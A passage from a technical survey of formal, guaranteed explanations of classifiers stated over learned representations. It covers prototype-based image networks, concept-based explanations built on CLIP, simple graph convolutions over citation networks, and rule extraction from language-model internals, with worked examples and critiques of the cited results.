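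The first property and the reference program together amount to an explanation: within the listed prompts, the type of unclosed opening quotation mark determines the choice. The third property resembles the minimality of an abductive explanation, but it concerns connections inside the network, not words.

With a finite list, a program can also check sufficiency by running the original classifier on every listed text that contains the fixed words, without a solver or access to the model's weights. Somani notes that running the model on every input was enough to check agreement with the reference program in the small-scale tests. The solver is useful for the fourth property, which covers infinitely many internal vectors.

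These proofs apply to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model, and Somani includes a counterexample from outside the list to mark their limit. The circuit's simplicity also doesn't carry over to similar tasks. Choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket follows the same logic as choosing a quotation mark, but the only circuit that was exact on that task kept all 144 attention heads.

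## Explanations stated over learned representations

Most of the work in a proof about a transformer is tracking the words that the explanation leaves free through the network's layers. An explanation can avoid this work by using parts of the latent representation (the values the network computes at an inner layer) instead of words or pixels. The proof then covers only the last part of the network, which may be simple enough to check without a solver. But the guarantee is about internal values, and a reader still has to find out which inputs produce them.

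### Networks that compare images with examples

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar patches from training images. In ProtoPNet, the original design, an encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, one per patch. The network compares these vectors with stored prototypes, which are vectors of patches from training images. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the image, called the activation. A final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations.

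Their example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. (The names of the prototypes are there to help the reader. The network doesn't produce them.)

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
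| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. If it shows only one, the explanation is that the royal beak has an activation of 8 and no other prototype has a higher one.

A second image might have activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The same explanation applies to it, but its scores are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it belongs to a different class from the first image. Similarly, the bank gave the two loan applicants the same reasons for opposite decisions.

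### A condition on the representation

Let $f$ be the encoder and $v$ the image, with class $c$. An abductive latent explanation is a set $\mathcal{E}$ of latent features that determines a condition $\phi_{\mathcal{E}}$ on the representation. The image itself meets this condition, and

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \ \phi_{\mathcal{E}}(f(x), f(v)) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

In an ordinary abductive explanation, the condition is that certain input features have their observed values. When the explanation is stated over learned representations, the condition can instead be on activations or on distances between patches and prototypes.

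For the penguin, two prototypes are enough. Suppose the royal beak stays at 8, the emperor neck patch stays at 3, and every other activation is at most 3. If $a_1, \dots, a_5$ are the activations in the order of the table, emperor's lead over royal is

$$10a_1 + 10a_2 + 2a_3 - 10a_4 - 15a_5 \ \le\ 30 + 30 + 6 - 80 - 0 = -14,$$

so royal always wins. The second image is no longer a counterexample, because its neck patch has an activation of 7.

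The top-$k$ method adds prototypes in order of activation until the predicted class beats every rival in the worst case. Because the last layer is linear, the worst case has each activation at whichever of its limits favours the rival.

The other two methods use geometry. Their explanations consist of patch-prototype pairs, with the distance between the patch and the prototype fixed in each pair. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, then by the triangle inequality the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the other prototype. Fixing one distance therefore limits the patch's similarity to every prototype in the network.

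The hypersphere method combines several distances to bound another. Suppose two prototypes are 6 apart and a patch is 5 from each. The patch must lie where two spheres of radius 5 meet, and a ball of radius 4 around the prototypes' midpoint contains all of those points. If a third prototype is 10 from the midpoint, its distance from the patch is between 6 and 14. If that prototype is also equally far from the other two, the triangle inequality alone would give a wider range, about 5.4 to 15.4.

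Both geometric methods add the closest pairs until the check passes, then try to remove each pair. Soria and colleagues prove that the result is sufficient and also call it subset-minimal. But the methods test each removal against their own bounds, so a pair may stay only because those bounds were loose or allowed activations that no image produces.

### Long explanations, computed quickly

The original paper gives no computing times, except that the hypersphere method exceeded a two-day limit on the larger images. In an August 2026 extension, *Beyond L_2*, Soria and colleagues timed all three methods on ProtoPNets trained to recognise flowers, cat and dog breeds, and birds. The table shows the average explanation size and computing time. Sizes are in prototypes for the top-$k$ method and in pairs for the other two.

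| Images | Top-$k$ | Triangle inequality | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 199 in 0.3 s | 5,273 in 60 s | 675 in 12 s |
| Oxford Pets | 99 in 0.1 s | 7,869 in 106 s | 733 in 3 s |
| CUB200 (birds) | 314 in 1.0 s | 1,950 in 214 s | 1,349 in 2,447 s |

An explanation that lists 99 prototypes is too long to help a person understand why a photograph was classified as a beagle. Much of the length can come from the method used to compute the explanation. On Pets, the triangle method returned more than ten times as many pairs as the hypersphere method for the same network. Soria and colleagues are therefore only partly right to present the length as a finding that prototype networks need many components before they can guarantee anything.

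The results count against the usual practice of showing about ten prototypes. On six of the seven datasets in the original paper, a guarantee required more than ten prototypes on average. The paper concludes that nearly all the usual explanations for these networks are misleading, but the averages don't establish this. For correctly classified cars, the average was 12.3, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

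Explanations were much longer when the network was wrong. For misclassified pets and birds, the triangle method had to include every possible pair, or 98,000 pairs for the birds. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long explanation as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

The extension covers networks that measure similarity in other ways. When similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, regions on the surface of a sphere replace the balls. When each prototype has its own spread, as in a Gaussian distribution, the program converts each score to a distance, applies the hypersphere method and converts the result back. In PIP-Net, a patch's similarities to all the prototypes add to 1, so if two named prototypes account for 0.7 and 0.2, no other prototype can score above 0.1 for that patch.

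PIP-Net also has few non-zero weights in its last layer, so few prototypes affect any one class. A method that starts from the prototypes with non-zero weights for the predicted class needed only 30 of them on Pets and took 0.08 seconds. The geometric methods for angles and for Gaussian prototypes both timed out on the bird dataset.

### Concepts with names

A prototype is a piece of a training image, so a person still has to work out what it depicts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a list of words such as "harbour" and "forest". It gets a vector for each word from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared vector space. A linear map converts a classifier's image vectors into vectors in that space and back.

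They then test what happens when they erase concepts from an image's vector. Let $b_j$ be 0 if concept $j$ is erased and 1 if it is kept, and let $h$ be the part of the network after the encoder. A set $X$ of concepts is sufficient for the image $v$ if

$$\forall b \in \{0,1\}^n: \ \Big[\bigwedge_{j \in X} (b_j = 1)\Big] \rightarrow h(\mathrm{erase}(f(v), b)) = c.$$

This resembles the rule under which each free word could either stay or be replaced by a mask. The alternatives are edited versions of one image's vector, whereas the prototype method covers every image that meets its condition. If {forest} is sufficient for one photograph of a deer, the classifier may still assign a different class to other photographs of forests.

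With 300 concepts, there are too many edited versions to check them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so one run with everything outside $X$ erased is enough. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it for their networks, and the guarantee fails wherever the assumption is false. For example, restoring "moving" to the fully masked toy review changed its class.

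The choice of erasure method also affects what the explanation covers. The paper's own method changes only the part of the vector that the listed concepts can describe and keeps the rest. So {forest} means "forest, together with everything about this image that the listed concepts don't describe". Another method, SPLiCE, rebuilds the vector from the concepts alone, which drops the undescribed part. For the VGG19 network, this often changed the class even when nothing was erased. When this happens, even the full list of concepts isn't sufficient, which can't happen under the ordinary definition.

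They tested five classifiers on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. For car images that one network classified correctly, a search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. But a few explanations recurred across many images. With the right erasure method, five or fewer explanations were enough for at least one to apply to each image in any of the four groups in the main results.

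Some of the most common explanations are strange. {Fairy} and {coal} were each sufficient for satellite images of annual crops, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} was sufficient for ships. The classifier might be relying on odd cues, or the direction labelled "sausage" might stand for something else in the image, and a proof about vectors can't show which.

### Documents in a citation network

An explanation of a model with an inner representation doesn't always need to name latent features. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) explains a simple graph convolution, a model that classifies each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. In three of the paper's four datasets, the nodes are documents, the links are citations and the features record which words occur in each document.

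The model averages features over documents up to two links away and then applies a linear classifier. Every step before the final choice of class is linear, so the score is a weighted sum over the original words. An explanation can therefore be stated as pairs of a document and a word, such as "the word 'gradient' in this cited paper". This doesn't work with attention, which isn't linear because it multiplies together values that depend on the input.

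Let $\delta_{u,j}$ be the amount that word $j$ in document $u$ adds to the predicted class's lead over a rival. A set $S$ of pairs is sufficient if, for every rival,

$$\sum_{(u,j) \in S} \delta_{u,j} + \sum_{(u,j) \notin S} \min(0, \delta_{u,j}) \ge 0,$$

where the second sum runs over the other words present. Suppose "backpropagation" in the paper itself adds 3, "gradient" in a cited paper adds 1, and "theorem" in another cited paper adds −2. Fixing "backpropagation" is enough, because the lead can't fall below $3 - 2 = 1$.

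This calculation holds the links, the trained weights and all the absent words fixed, and only allows words that are present to be erased. If a cited paper gains a word worth −4, the total lead falls from 2 to −2 and the class changes, even though "backpropagation" is still there. Cavalcante and Rocha describe the explanation as holding however the other entries are set, but their formula doesn't cover added words. It also doesn't cover a new citation, which would change the weights of the existing words in the sum.

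Even with these restrictions, explanations could be long. The median length was 32 pairs on Cora, a network of 2,708 documents, and 292 on the larger PubMed network, where the longest explanation had 45,288 pairs. A decision tree trained on the explanations describes the whole model. On Cora, its 77 rules reproduced 90.7% of the model's decisions on test documents, but these rules have no guarantee.

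### Which inputs does a latent guarantee cover?

The penguin explanation covers every image in which the royal beak has an activation of 8, the neck patch has an activation of 3 and no other activation exceeds 3. This set is precise, but the explanation gives no way to recognise its images by eye, so someone with a new photograph has to run the encoder to find out whether it qualifies. An image of noise might also qualify if one of its patches happened to produce a vector close to the prototype.

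Another problem is that the condition requires exact values, so a guarantee over "every input whose representation meets the condition" may in practice cover almost no photograph except the original. In a trained network, a second photograph of the same bird might give the beak an activation of 7.93 or 8.04, and the condition would exclude it.

The published methods fix the named activations at exact values, but the definition also allows ranges, which would help. The penguin proof still works if the beak's activation is at least 8 and the neck patch's is at most 3, because a higher beak activation or a lower neck patch activation only increases royal's lead. With more classes, a higher activation may help the predicted class against one rival and hurt it against another, so some activations would need both a lower and an upper limit.

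Turning the guarantee into one about pixels would require proving that every image with certain pixels fixed meets the condition. That means bounding the encoder's output, which latent explanations were designed to avoid.

### What a text version would need

A text version first needs latent features that people can read. Word-vector coordinates are unsuitable because an explanation that lists them depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. In the toy review, "dull" has the vector (−2.0, 0.4), and the classifier adds up the first coordinates. If we rotate every vector by 45 degrees and adjust the classifier to match, "dull" becomes about (−1.7, −1.1) and every review still gets the same class, but an explanation that needed only first coordinates now needs both. Explanations based on distances to prototypes avoid this problem because rotation doesn't change those distances.

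Suppose a review classifier compared the contextual vector at each position with prototypes taken from training reviews, such as the vector of "waste" in "a waste of two hours". If it kept the highest similarity for each prototype and applied a linear last layer, the top-$k$ method would work unchanged. The attention layers would add no computation to the proof itself, since the program would need to run them only once.

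Unlike explanations that fix word positions, such a guarantee would also cover texts of any length. A review produces one activation per prototype whether it has five words or five hundred, so the condition applies in both cases.

Readers would still be likely to misread such an explanation. If the program highlighted "waste" as the best match, the proof would be about the word's contextual vector, which could be quite different in "not a waste of time". A guarantee about words would require proving both that every allowed text containing the fixed words meets the latent condition and that the condition forces the class. The latent methods already prove the second claim. Proving the first requires bounds on the attention layers over all the free words, with regions that stand for real substitutes, so the problems of verification time and the embedding gap return.

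None of these papers tests a text version of a latent explanation. Canizales and colleagues plan to apply their method to language models and expect explaining generated text to require concepts that can change over time.

### Readable variables without a proof

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives readable explanations of how large language models classify text, but it fits its rules to data instead of proving them. It starts with a model fine-tuned for a task such as spam detection, then uses the Jacobian lens to translate the model's internal vectors into scores for words in its vocabulary. Each variable in the rules is a word, which is "on" if it scores near the top at any position in a chosen range of layers.

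The program keeps the variables that differ most in frequency between the classes the model predicts. It then uses them to fit a single rule for all texts, which is either a weighted sum or a short logical formula. Across six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the model's decisions on average, and a weighted sum of 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. Always predicting the more common class would have reproduced 50% to 57%, depending on the task.

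| Task | 16 internal variables | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 66.3% |

Each variable is named after a word, but the name labels an internal event rather than an occurrence of that word in the text. On average, the named word was present for only 9.8% of activations. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at "soooo", though the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. As with "sausage", the ordinary meaning of a name may be a poor guide to the event it labels.

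There is some evidence that the variables track what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues deleted the words where the most influential variable was on, the model's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words.

Agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule can agree with an accurate classifier just by being good at the task. A rule with weights fitted to the correct labels instead of the model's predictions still reproduced 88.7% of the model's decisions. The model's mistakes are a better test. The original rule reproduced 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for rules based on words in the text.

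An average of 88.8% also means that the rule gives the wrong account of about one decision in nine, and a reader can't tell which. Requiring a proof would not simply fix this. In a prototype network, fixing all the activations guarantees the class because they alone determine it, but J-Miner's variables capture only part of the model's internal state. Even the best single variable left nearly a quarter of decisions unexplained, so texts with the same value must often get different classes. The same is probably true of texts that match on all 16 variables in a task like sarcasm, and where it is, no set of those variables is enough to guarantee the class.

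In a further experiment, a small separate model predicted the 16 variables from the text, and the fixed rule used those predictions. In the better version, agreement with the original classifier rose to 93.3%, although the small model got about four of the 16 variables wrong on average. Its errors tended to push the rule towards the classifier's answer. A rule can therefore match the classifier's decisions more closely while describing the internal evidence less accurately.
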